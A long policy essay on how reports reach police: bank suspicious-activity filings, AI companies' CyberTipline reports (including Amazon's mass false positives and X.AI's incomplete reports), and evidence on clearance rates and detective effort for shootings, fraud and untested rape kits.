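In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to discourage some unnecessary filing. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report just because a transaction is close to $10,000. regreport.info's *FinCEN, financial institution regulators add answers to SAR frequently asked questions* (2025) adds that banks do not have to keep reviewing a customer they have reported, or document a decision not to file. A Treasury official quoted in FinCEN (2025) said the wider aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

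A bank saves little effort by being selective if it writes a long justification every time it decides not to file a report. Removing that work makes it easier not to report, which has a similar effect to Takáts's fee.

A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would go further by reducing the threat of punishment. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running the programme, and only after consulting FinCEN. FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

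In Takáts's terms, the proposal would move banks up the table. That would help banks in the bottom row, but a bank in the middle row might stop looking for suspicious transactions. Too little monitoring and too much reporting can exist at the same time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had left large volumes of transactions unmonitored. Meanwhile, other banks were filing reports they considered pointless.

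The proposal does not fix the lack of feedback. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, notes that it does not address the reporting requirements or call for law enforcement to be more open about how it uses the reports. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher reporting thresholds that would account for how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described the overhaul as still a proposal in late October, with disagreement over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. GAO lists all four of its 2024 recommendations on currency reports as open, including one to reduce the number of reports that nobody uses.

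### What carries over to AI companies

Like banks, AI companies are uncertain what a customer intends, and if they were liable only for the attackers they missed, they would have the same reason to file reports to protect themselves. Their reports of child abuse images, which US law already requires, are the closest match to the bank reporting system.

OpenAI makes roughly 200 referrals about violence a quarter, which would come to about 800 a year. American businesses file 6,000 times as many suspicious activity reports. At OpenAI's current volume, police are unlikely to overlook a threat because the company has sent them too many referrals, though they may still lack the staff to investigate it.

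Almost all of these referrals are leads. A currency report can still be useful if someone first searches for it five years later, but police must act on a report that a man plans to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month before then. If they opened only 5.4% of such reports, the system would have failed, regardless of what they later found in the archive.

An archive of AI referrals would also be harder to search and justify. Banks verify their customers' identities, and their reports often include a taxpayer number, whereas an AI company may know only an email address. Chats can also reveal far more than a record of a cash deposit, including about people who have done nothing wrong. Banking already has a less intrusive method. In 2025, law enforcement agencies asked banks, through FinCEN, about 6,883 people suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and received 64,259 positive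 responses. The data on everyone else stayed with the banks. Police could similarly ask AI companies about a named suspect, with a judge's approval, instead of collecting chats in advance.

Two of Takáts's assumptions fit AI companies less well. An AI company can send police the whole conversation, so its report can contain more than a statement of suspicion, although the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had left out ChatGPT's replies. If the company keeps the chats and its reviewers' notes, a court can also see later what the reviewers knew. The law could then penalise careless decisions instead of every missed attack, which would give companies less reason to report everyone. Judges would have to guard against hindsight, because a violent story looks much more like a warning after its author has killed someone.

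Referrals of AI misuse also get too little feedback, but this should be much easier to fix. The agencies that receive 200 referrals a quarter could send back a few lines on each, which no police force could do for the 4.8 million reports that banks file each year.

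## What becomes of child-abuse reports from AI companies

US law requires AI companies to report any images of child sexual abuse they find to the CyberTipline, the national system for reports of online child sexual exploitation. A nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs the system. OpenAI filed 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Companies can decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a user who describes a shooting, and OpenAI refers users to the police over violence about twice a day.

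### From the company to a detective

Companies must report the abuse images they know about, but they don't have to look for them. This is because companies that searched on Congress's orders would be acting for the government, which usually needs a warrant under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. A court could throw out whatever they found without one. A company that doesn't scan has little to report. In 2023, Facebook filed 17.8 million reports, Apple 267 and Telegram none, according to Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*.

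Since 2024, companies have also had to report child sex trafficking and attempts to lure children into sexual acts. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty, so it is not evidence that trafficking grew twelvefold.

When a report arrives, NCMEC uses whatever the company sent, such as an internet address, to work out where the user is. It also looks for signs that a child is in immediate danger and compares the files with those its staff have already labelled. It then passes the report to police in the user's area. In the United States, the report usually goes to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which may investigate, hand it to a local police department, or close it.

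NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, nearly all of them from companies. About 77% concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 to the police as urgent, or about one in 400. More than 10% of the companies' reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened. Federal agents can still see those reports, but NCMEC cannot send them to a particular local force.

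### Why companies report too much

A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million for later failures, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. It faces no fine for filing a useless report, as Alex Stamos, one of Grossman's co-authors, points out in Moderated Content's *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*.

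If one unreported abuse image in 10,000 brought the full $850,000 fine, failing to report an abuse image would cost the company $85 on average. If an automated report cost 10 cents, the formula for blocking accounts implies that the company would save money by reporting any image with more than about a 0.12% chance of being illegal, even if only one report in 800 were right. Banks have the same incentive to report on weak suspicion in the "crying wolf" model.

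The law is milder than this example suggests, because the fine applies only to a company that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, according to the US Code as reproduced on the site CustomsMobile. A reviewer who mistakes a 17-year-old for a 22-year-old has probably not broken the law. But the people who make these decisions don't feel safe. One platform employee told Grossman and colleagues, "No one blesses you and says you've done what you need to do."

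At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed federal law for the company's over-reporting, according to Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*. He was responding to testimony from state officials that many of Meta's tips were "trash".

The law can explain why Meta reports doubtful images, but not the other faults that NCMEC found. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found consistency and quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports about luring and trafficking, many of which police could not pursue. Meta also sent duplicates and violent material unrelated to child exploitation, neither of which the law requires companies to report. In 2026 Meta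 changed its process to ensure that its reports meet the legal threshold, which suggests that it could have been more selective earlier.

### Amazon's million reports

Before training AI models on material from the public web, Amazon scans it for known abuse images, removes any matches and reports them. Its account for these reports, Amazon AI Services, filed 30,759 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg, "This is really an outlier" (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, The Star, 2026).

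Amazon's scanner checked image hashes against a database of known abuse images. A looser matching threshold catches more near-copies but also more unrelated pictures. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives.

On 8 April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked Amazon to explain its reports. Amazon (2026) replied two weeks later with the results of a human review:

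| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about AI training data in 2025 | 1,098,047 | 100% |
| Confirmed abuse images | 4,376 | 0.40% |
| False positives, which Amazon retracted | 1,093,671 | 99.60% |

The precision of these reports was therefore 0.4%, lower than the 0.9% in the base-rate example, and for the same reason. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800.

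A loose detection setting makes sense for cleaning training data, because throwing away a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects the dataset. It makes much less sense for deciding what to send to the police, because a report needs far better evidence than a deletion. Amazon used the same flag for both decisions.

The reports also contained almost no usable information. NCMEC said that none of them included a location or a suspect. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. Even when a picture from the public web has no account holder for police to trace, NCMEC can use its web address to ask the site's host to take it down. Amazon later supplied the web addresses it had for the confirmed images.

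Checking the images before filing would have been cheap. At ten seconds each, reviewing all 1,098,047 would have taken about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of work for one person. At $25 an hour, the review would have cost about $76,000, less than a tenth of the maximum fine for one missed report. Reviewers would have had to look at more than 4,000 real abuse images, a serious burden, but someone at Amazon eventually had to do that anyway. The company now has people confirm what its scanner finds on the public web before it files a report.

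### How a checkbox misled the public

In July 2025, before anyone outside Amazon knew about the false positives, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000. The article ran under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet.

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explains the mistake. The CyberTipline form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies might tick it for a picture that AI had made, a user's written request for such a picture, or an old photograph that a user had uploaded to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it because it had found the files in AI training data.

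The supposed surge was much smaller than the headline suggested. In January 2026, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated images, so at least 78% of the 485,000 reports did not involve them. Most of Amazon's reports later turned out not to show abuse at all. If Amazon's first 380,000 reports were right as often as the year's reports as a whole, only about 1,500 of them concerned real abuse images.

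By then, the original figure had influenced politics. A press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. In early 2026, Grassley wrote to NCMEC citing 440,419 AI-related reports for the same six months. The Times had published a correction the day after its article, explaining that the total included attempts to create images. But Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still did not describe what Amazon was reporting.

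Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences when it began filing them. NCMEC controlled the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox to mean different things. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its system to allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide how much to tell it. It also said Amazon had not even included the files or their digital fingerprints, and that it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

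There is still a real and growing problem behind the inflated figure. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the AI-related reports for 2025, leaving out Amazon's:

| What the report was about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Abuse images in training data | over 12,000 |
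| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but the report doesn't make clear how | over 133,000 |

About 40% of these reports are in the last row, so the totals for the other rows could be much too low. The checkbox led to an overcount of reports about AI-made images, even though companies failed to label most of the AI-made images and videos they sent. Between 2023 and 2025, they labelled just over 11,000 of these files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

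News coverage has become more careful. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) used a total that apparently excludes Amazon's reports, and warned that the total counts tips rather than victims.

### Reports that lead nowhere

NCMEC names the 12 companies that each sent it at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to locate the offence in more than half of those reports. At least four of the 12 are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, X.AI, the image-generation company Invoke AI, and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. Amazon's reports alone account for up to half of the company reports for which NCMEC could not locate the offence.

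X.AI, the maker of Grok, sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports in 2025. NCMEC found that over 90% were initially unusable because they contained too little information about the user. The two organisations' accounts of what happened next differ. Fernández (2026), writing for X.AI, says the company received NCMEC's feedback in late 2025 and promptly arranged a meeting. NCMEC says it met X.AI's staff and eventually had to take the problem to X Corp., the company behind the social network. Both say X.AI then resubmitted its earlier reports with more information.

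X.AI resubmitted reports about 28,255 users. If those users account for all 135,000 reports, they average nearly five each. A police officer who received five reports separately might open five files on the same person. Fernández says that every report X.AI has filed in 2026 includes the user's name, email address and phone number where the company has them, and internet addresses that help to locate the user. Since a company already has much of this information in its account records, adding it should cost far less than building a better detector.

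NCMEC saw significant improvements in the quality of reports from X.AI and Amazon in early 2026. Quality can also get worse. The dating app Grindr, for example, included some location information in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025.

OpenAI is not on NCMEC's list, but its totals are also hard to interpret. It filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The figure for the first half of 2026 is 69% higher than the 2025 figure. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The increase could come from more users, better detection, more abuse or a change in how the company files. A count of the users it reported would be more informative.

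### Which report to open first

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day. But the researchers concluded that volume was only part of the problem, because officers also cannot tell which reports matter most.

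Two reports may each describe a man who uploaded one old abuse image under a false name. If police investigate both, they may find nothing more about the first man and discover that the second is abusing a child, but they could not have known from the reports which to choose. One report of a single image led to five arrests, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer told researchers that many big cases come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

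Officers remember these cases because they were surprising, so the cases don't show how often a seemingly minor report involves ongoing abuse, and nobody knows the rate. A task force could estimate it by fully investigating a random sample of its low-priority reports, much as an AI company could check a sample of the flags its reviewers never open. This would take detectives away from cases that look more urgent, but it would show how well the task force prioritizes reports.

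Some reports waste time more predictably. People share certain sexual images of children as jokes or out of outrage, and companies still have to report them. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a typical detective's morning in which three of eight new reports contain the same well-known meme. Closing them takes 15 minutes. The reporting form has a box for memes, but companies often leave it blank.

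Court rulings have made sorting the reports harder. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC is part of the government or acts for it. In 2021, another ruled that the authorities need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company had already viewed it. Other courts also allow them to open a file without a warrant if it matches a known image, but many officers get one anyway to be safe. They may spend hours on the paperwork for a file that turns out to be the same meme.

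Two estimates put the share of reports sent to the US task forces that lead to an arrest at 5% and 7.6%. The first comes from testimony to Congress in 2023 and the second from an interview with one officer, so neither is a reliable national statistic. Another officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed over sexual images. Such contact can prevent a suicide even if the blackmailer is abroad and is never arrested, so the arrest rate understates what the reports achieve.

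### What would help

Better reporting forms would be an easy first step. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies state who was involved, what they found, where and when it happened, and whether AI made the image. It also proposes putting everything about one user or incident into one report. These proposals are sensible, but more fields will help only if companies fill them in, and nearly all of the form is currently voluntary.

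NCMEC is reluctant to publish written instructions because courts might treat companies as government agents if NCMEC told them what to search for or report. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* suggests that another nonprofit publish the list of important fields instead. NCMEC has also built a way for police to tell companies which reports were useful, but police rarely use it. Of the Snapchat reports on which police did give feedback, they judged over 80% unusable.

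Public embarrassment seems to push companies to fix faulty reports when private advice does not. One company told Grossman and colleagues that NCMEC's emails about its reports were so kind that it missed how serious the problem was. It investigated only after learning that NCMEC would put it on a public list. In August 2026, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies in Grassley's inquiry had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The committee credits the inquiry, but X.AI had finished resubmitting its reports by 10 January, three months before Grassley wrote to it. NCMEC's letter describes better reports, but the committee's summary gives no count of additional arrests or rescues.

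Having a person look at each file before the company reports it would remove most false positives like Amazon's. It would also let police open the real images without a warrant, as long as the company recorded that someone had viewed them. Even Meta could do this for pictures. At ten seconds each, checking one picture for each of 11 million reports would take about 15 people working for a year. Conversations take longer, and at 12 minutes each, Meta's 1.2 million reports about luring and trafficking would take about 120 people. Companies would need to send the most urgent cases first, so that reports of old photographs do not delay reports about a child in danger.

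NCMEC also needs better software that could link reports from different platforms with nearly identical usernames, or flag internet addresses that have appeared in earlier abuse cases. Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC struggles to improve its software because technology companies hire away its engineers. The need will grow as AI produces more new images. Stamos describes a day when NCMEC received a million reports and took weeks to recover, even though most contained the same meme and staff could group and clear them together. A million different AI-generated images would be far harder to clear because they would not match the fingerprints of known images.

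None of these improvements replaces investigators. Suppose a detective receives 2,000 reports a year, and 400 of them are memes that take 15 minutes each to close. Labelling all the memes correctly would save 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. One task force officer told the researchers that a single tip can take six months of work, including search warrants, interviews and examining devices. He said that even ten more detectives like him would not be enough without a team to help with this work.

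In 2023, the 61 task forces received 908,762 reports and shared $40.8 million in federal funding, or about $45 per report, though they also draw on local police officers and budgets. Some local departments have left the task force network, partly because they fear being sued if they receive a report and act too slowly. More money for detectives and forensic staff would let the task forces investigate more of the good reports they already have. Improving the reports would cost less and could start sooner, but much of the benefit would be a longer list of cases that deserve investigation.

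## Why police leave many crimes unsolved despite having evidence

Detectives who receive a tip from an AI company also investigate shootings, burglaries and frauds, and they leave most of those unsolved too. In some cases they have no useful evidence, but in others they have an untested blood sample or a witness who might talk if a detective returned.

### What a clearance rate counts

The *clearance rate* is the share of recorded crimes that police close, usually by an arrest. The FBI also counts cases that police close by "exceptional means", when they believe they know who did it but can't take the case further, for example because the suspect has died or the prosecutor finds the evidence too weak. *Unsolved Shootings* (Cook, 2026) puts these at about one in ten homicide clearances.

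| Crimes in the United States, 2025 | Share cleared |
|---|---|
| Murder | about 66.5% |
| All violent crime | 47.4% |
| Property crime | 17.4% |

The last two figures come from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The murder figure is crime analyst Asher's estimate from the FBI's monthly data, published in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (2026). Murders make up only about 1% of violent crimes, so the rate for other violent crimes is also about 47%.

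A clearance rate can exceed 100% because the FBI divides all the crimes police cleared in a year, including crimes from earlier years, by the number of new crimes (The Marshall Project, 2022). In 2025, Los Angeles police solved 156 of that year's 230 homicides, or 68%. They also solved 78 older homicides, and Police1 reports that counting these raised the rate to 101%.

The clearance rate also tends to rise when crime falls. If detectives have time to solve 60 murders a year, they clear 60% of 100 murders but 75% of 80. Police cleared about 61% of murders in 2024 and 66.5% in 2025, probably the highest rate since 1999. But the number of murders fell by 18% in 2025, so police cleared roughly a tenth fewer murders than the year before.

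The clearance rate can fall while police work improves. American police reported clearing over 90% of homicides in the early 1960s but only about 60% by the 1990s. Cook and a colleague found that the share of homicides ending in a conviction rose over the same period. They think police used to arrest people rather casually, especially when the victim was Black, and later waited until they had a case that would stand up in court.

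An arrest also does not always lead to a conviction. In Durham, North Carolina, police made an arrest in 16% of non-fatal shootings between 2017 and 2021, but prosecutors took up only 11%, and some of those cases were still in the courts years later. Comparing cities is even harder, because a city with many gang shootings has more difficult cases than one where most killers are the victims' husbands.

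### Fraud in England and Wales

Most AI misuse probably resembles fraud more than murder, and police give fraud far less attention. The Crown Prosecution Service cites an estimate of more than 4 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, or 45% of all crime in the national victim survey. Responding to an earlier government strategy, the defence and security think tank RUSI said fraud received about 1% of police resources. That strategy promised 400 new officers, which would be roughly one for every 10,000 of those frauds.

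Police investigate few frauds. Victims report less than a third of them, and police consider just 3.5% of the reported ones suitable for investigation, according to research cited by The Police Foundation, another think tank. So at most 12 of every 1,000 frauds are both reported and considered suitable. Even fewer must lead to a charge, since some investigations fail.

In the year to March 2025, the number of frauds referred to police for investigation rose by 104%, but the number of fraud outcomes they recorded rose by only 3%, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Fraud investigations are slow, so some of the extra cases may produce outcomes later. But one would expect this gap if investigators were already fully occupied.

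A £50 online shopping scam needs less work than a stabbing, so fraud should not necessarily get 45% of police time. In *Police response to fraud*, the police inspectorate HMICFRS calls fraud's low priority "understandable" given forces' other work. It accepts that police can't investigate every case, but wants them to identify and protect vulnerable victims.

### Fatal and non-fatal shootings in Boston

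A murder and an assault may differ only in whether the bullet hit an artery, but police usually investigate the murder much harder. Researchers can therefore compare the two kinds of shootings to study what the extra effort achieves.

Cook, Braga and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Gun Murders Have a Higher Clearance Rate Than Gunshot Assaults?*, compared 204 fatal shootings in Boston between 2010 and 2014 with a sample of 231 that the victims survived. The circumstances and the victims were nearly indistinguishable. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the results:

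| | Fatal shootings | Non-fatal shootings |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two days | 11% | 11% |
| Arrest later | 32% | 8% |
| No arrest | 57% | 81% |

The gap in solve rates between fatal and non-fatal cases arose entirely after the second day. The paper's explanation is that police solve easy cases quickly whether or not the victim dies. After that, homicide detectives keep working, while detectives with non-fatal cases move on to the next one.

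The case files support this. Slides from an early version of the study, Cook, in *Policing Gun Violence*, show that detectives typically held seven interviews at the scene of a fatal shooting and four at a non-fatal one. Later they typically held two more interviews and obtained a search warrant in fatal cases, but did neither in non-fatal ones. The gap was also widest where cases were hardest. In gang and drug shootings, police made an arrest in 40% of fatal cases and 12% of non-fatal ones, compared with 67% and 56% in personal disputes. (There were fewer than 30 personal disputes in each group.)

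Police did not assign the additional effort at random, however, and a death can also affect whether people cooperate. Witnesses may be more willing to help catch a killer. A surviving victim may know who fired but refuse to say, out of fear or distrust of the police, and prosecutors are reluctant to proceed without the victim's testimony. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore reflect differences in cooperation that more detectives could not have eliminated.

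Effort and cooperation are hard to separate, because detectives get people to cooperate partly by spending time on them. Witnesses from the scene were important in similar shares of the solved cases, 62% of the fatal and 65% of the non-fatal. But they helped solve 27% of all fatal cases and only 12% of all non-fatal ones. Homicide detectives seem to have solved a larger share of their cases than their colleagues did, using much the same methods.

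### An older study that found detectives made little difference

The Boston result conflicts with a famous 1970s RAND Corporation study, led by Peter Greenwood, of how American police departments investigated serious crimes. The study found that most solved cases depended on what victims and witnesses told the first officers to arrive, and that detectives' later work contributed little. This suggested that departments could manage with fewer detectives.

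Both findings may be correct. The RAND researchers mainly looked at how police had solved cases under ordinary conditions, in which most cases got little attention after the first day or two. Boston's non-fatal shootings fit that description, since about 58% of arrests came within two days, compared with about 26% for fatal shootings. A study of the non-fatal cases alone could easily have concluded that later detective work was a waste of time, because police had done so little of it.

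RAND's finding still matters for fraud and other crimes without witnesses. More time helps a detective who has people to interview, but it may help much less when the victim knows only a false name and a deleted account.

### Cities that gave shootings their own detectives

In 2020, Denver created a team to investigate non-fatal shootings as thoroughly as murders. Until then, these cases went to district officers who each handled more than 250 cases of all kinds a year. One officer told the police chief that he could work on a shooting for about 48 hours before he had to move on to new cases, according to The Marshall Project's *One City’s Surprising Tactic to Reduce Gun Violence* (2023). The new team's detectives got overtime pay, two weeks of training from a former homicide investigator, and cars to take home so they could drive straight to shootings at night.

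In its first year the team investigated 142 shootings. It made arrests or issued warrants in 72, closed seven by exceptional means and decided that ten had not been crimes, often because people had shot themselves by accident and lied about it. Excluding those ten, the clearance rate was 60%.

It is less clear how much of an improvement this was, because sources give different figures for the earlier clearance rate. The Marshall Project reports that police had previously cleared one in six non-fatal shootings by arrest. 9News' *Denver police are solving more nonfatal shootings with a new unit* gives roughly 25%, and Schmelzer (2020) gives 39% for 2019. The department had no system for counting non-fatal shootings before then, so analysts had to search thousands of assault records by hand. The clearance rate either rose by half or more than tripled, depending on which earlier figure is right.

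The rate then slipped to 54% in 2022 as the caseload grew. Something similar happened in Newburgh and Utica, two small cities where New York State paid for dedicated investigators, a crime analyst and faster laboratory work. Cochran and Worden (2022), in *Beyond impunity*, found a dramatic early improvement in Newburgh and a smaller one in Utica, but clearance rates fell in both cities as cases accumulated. This decline suggests that detectives' time mattered more than the novelty of a new unit.

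St. Paul, Minnesota, copied Denver in January 2024 with a team of eight investigators. Its clearance rate rose from 38% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune. But neighbouring Minneapolis, which did not announce its own team until May 2026, also improved, from a historical level of around 30% to 47% in 2025 (Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder, 2026). So part of St. Paul's gain may have come from something that helped both cities, such as the nationwide fall in shootings.

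An earlier reform in Boston had a better comparison group. From 2011 the city hired more homicide detectives, trained and supervised them more closely, and standardised their procedures. Clearance rates improved relative to trends in other parts of Massachusetts and the country, according to the Manhattan Institute. A national trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the comparison can't show whether the extra detectives or the new procedures contributed more to the improvement.

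These programmes cost money. *The Case to Improve Clearance Rates* (Guerra and Pierce, 2026), a memo that argues for federal funding, cites a recommended limit of about six homicides or 10 to 12 non-fatal shootings a year for each detective. A city with 600 non-fatal shootings a year would need at least 50 detectives for those alone. In 2022, Oakland detectives each managed more than two dozen homicides, and the city cleared 36% of them.

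### Evidence that nobody tested

After a rape, a nurse may spend hours collecting swabs and clothing from the victim for a *sexual assault kit*. In 2009, a prosecutor's office in Detroit discovered that the police had left more than 11,000 of these kits in a storage building, most of them untested. Researchers led by the psychologist Rebecca Campbell traced this to a shortage of staff and money, and to officers who did not believe the victims.

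Many of the rape kits contained useful evidence. Campbell's team followed the testing of about 1,600 kits, which produced 455 matches in the national DNA database. Some of these matches linked one man to several rapes, including cases that police had put aside as one person's word against another's.

After a DNA match, a detective still has to find the man, the victim has to be willing to go through the case again, and a prosecutor has to take it on. Houston tested about 6,600 old rape kits and got 850 matches. By early 2015, prosecutors had charged 29 people, and six had been convicted. That was an early count, and some matches would never lead to a new charge because they confirmed a suspect who was already known to police or already convicted. In other cases, the legal deadline for prosecution may have passed.

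Cuyahoga County in Ohio, which includes Cleveland, set up a task force of investigators and prosecutors to work on the results as they arrived. By 2020, it had indicted more than 700 people from several thousand kits. The county had more time than Houston had by 2015, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but it could not have brought those indictments without people to reopen the cases.

More than 52,780 rape kits were still untested in July 2026, according to Guerra and Pierce, counting only the states that keep a tally. Tests on guns and bullets are also slow. In a study of nine American cities, they took six months on average, and by then the results rarely helped police make an arrest.

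### When better evidence does raise arrests

The strongest experiment on these questions supports better evidence rather than more detectives. In a 2008 study by John Roman and colleagues at the Urban Institute, police in five American communities collected DNA from property crimes, mostly burglaries. The researchers randomly chose which samples the laboratory would test straight away. Police made an arrest in 16% of the cases with tested DNA, compared with 8% of the others.

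This method suits burglary because there is often no witness, so extra interviews would achieve little, and a burglar with a previous conviction may already be in the database. Each additional arrest cost about $14,000, which is a lot to spend on one stolen television but easier to justify if the burglar would have broken into another 20 homes.

Even in this experiment, police identified a suspect in 31% of the tested cases but arrested one in only 16%, so about half of the identifications had not led to an arrest. A department that doubled its testing without adding staff to look for the suspects might see a smaller benefit than police did in the experiment.

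Video can also help police solve crimes. The criminologist Matthew Ashby examined about 250,000 crimes on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. For nearly every type of crime, police solved a larger share of the cases with useful footage than of those without it. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because an officer is more likely to call a recording useful if it solved the case.

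Chicago had 35,000 public cameras, but detectives lacked the time, training and equipment to collect and study the footage. In 2019 the police opened three centres where trained officers did this for them. By the end of the first year, the amount of video evidence had doubled. The share of homicides in which police arrested a suspect and prosecutors charged them rose from 18% in 2018 to 25% in 2020, even as killings surged and clearance rates fell elsewhere.

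Cook, who led the evaluation, says conditions in 2020 were too unusual for it to prove that the centres caused the rise. Detectives also told his team that prosecutors began to expect a video compilation with each arrest. If so, the centres may have strengthened cases that would have gone to court anyway, and a count of prosecutions would not include that benefit.

Ballistics evidence shows a similar pattern. In Milwaukee, the clearance rate for non-fatal shootings that a database had linked to another shooting rose from 23% to 36% between 2014 and 2017, while the rate for other shootings stayed the same. A link between two shootings gives detectives more witnesses and more places to look, but they still have to follow up on those leads.

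The DNA and video programmes were therefore only partly improvements in detection. In both, police had already collected the evidence or could easily get it, and the improvement came from paying people to process it. An AI company whose logs contain a scammer's payment details is in much the same position as Chicago was with its cameras.

### Why certainty deters more than severity

An unsolved crime also affects what other people expect to happen if they commit a crime. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a 20% chance of five years in prison deters people more than a 10% chance of ten years, even though both come to one year on average.

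But people care less about the distant future. Suppose that someone minds each further year in prison 20% less than the one before. To them, a five-year sentence is about 3.4 times as bad as a one-year sentence, and a ten-year sentence is about 4.5 times as bad. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore makes the threat only a third worse, while doubling the chance of being caught makes it twice as bad. Many offenders also have little idea what sentence they would get, and they can lose a job or a marriage over an arrest however long the sentence is.

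Most of Nagin's evidence concerned police who were visibly present and could prevent a crime. The evidence that solving crimes deters other people is weaker. Despite the additional arrests, Denver's homicide rate stayed high through 2022 and began to fall in 2023.

The evidence on *focused deterrence* is more encouraging. In this approach, police and community leaders warn particular people that further violence will bring a response, and offer them help to stop. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Gun violence reduction in Baltimore; solving nonfatal shootings* (2026) describes a study of one Baltimore district where shootings and homicides fell within 18 months by about a third compared with similar neighbourhoods. Total arrests stayed flat, but arrests for serious violence rose sharply. The researchers could not attribute most of the decline to any single part of the programme, so deterrence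 was one of several likely causes.

A longer maximum sentence would probably deter few people from committing online fraud in Britain, because the police consider at most about one case in 80 suitable for investigation. Offenders who don't expect to be investigated have little reason to find out what the maximum sentence is.

### What changes when the offender uses AI

The detectives in Boston and Denver usually had a crime scene and a suspect who lived nearby. An AI-assisted scam may have victims in one country, operators in another and bank accounts in a third, while the AI company holds the chats in the United States. Foreign police may have to request those chats under a treaty, which can take months. The Police Foundation's *A ‘victimless crime’?* describes Britain as using "a 1960s local policing structure" against crime that crosses borders.

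Microsoft sued a network that had used stolen login details to make Microsoft's AI services produce forbidden images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities. In February 2025 the company named four members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An American court could order the seizure of the group's website, but it could not easily reach all four men.

Authorities sometimes seize a suspect's money without gaining custody of the suspect. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company has denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 but sent him to China rather than the United States. The case did not depend on AI, but prosecutors would face the same obstacles in pursuing the Cambodian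 networks that OpenAI banned.

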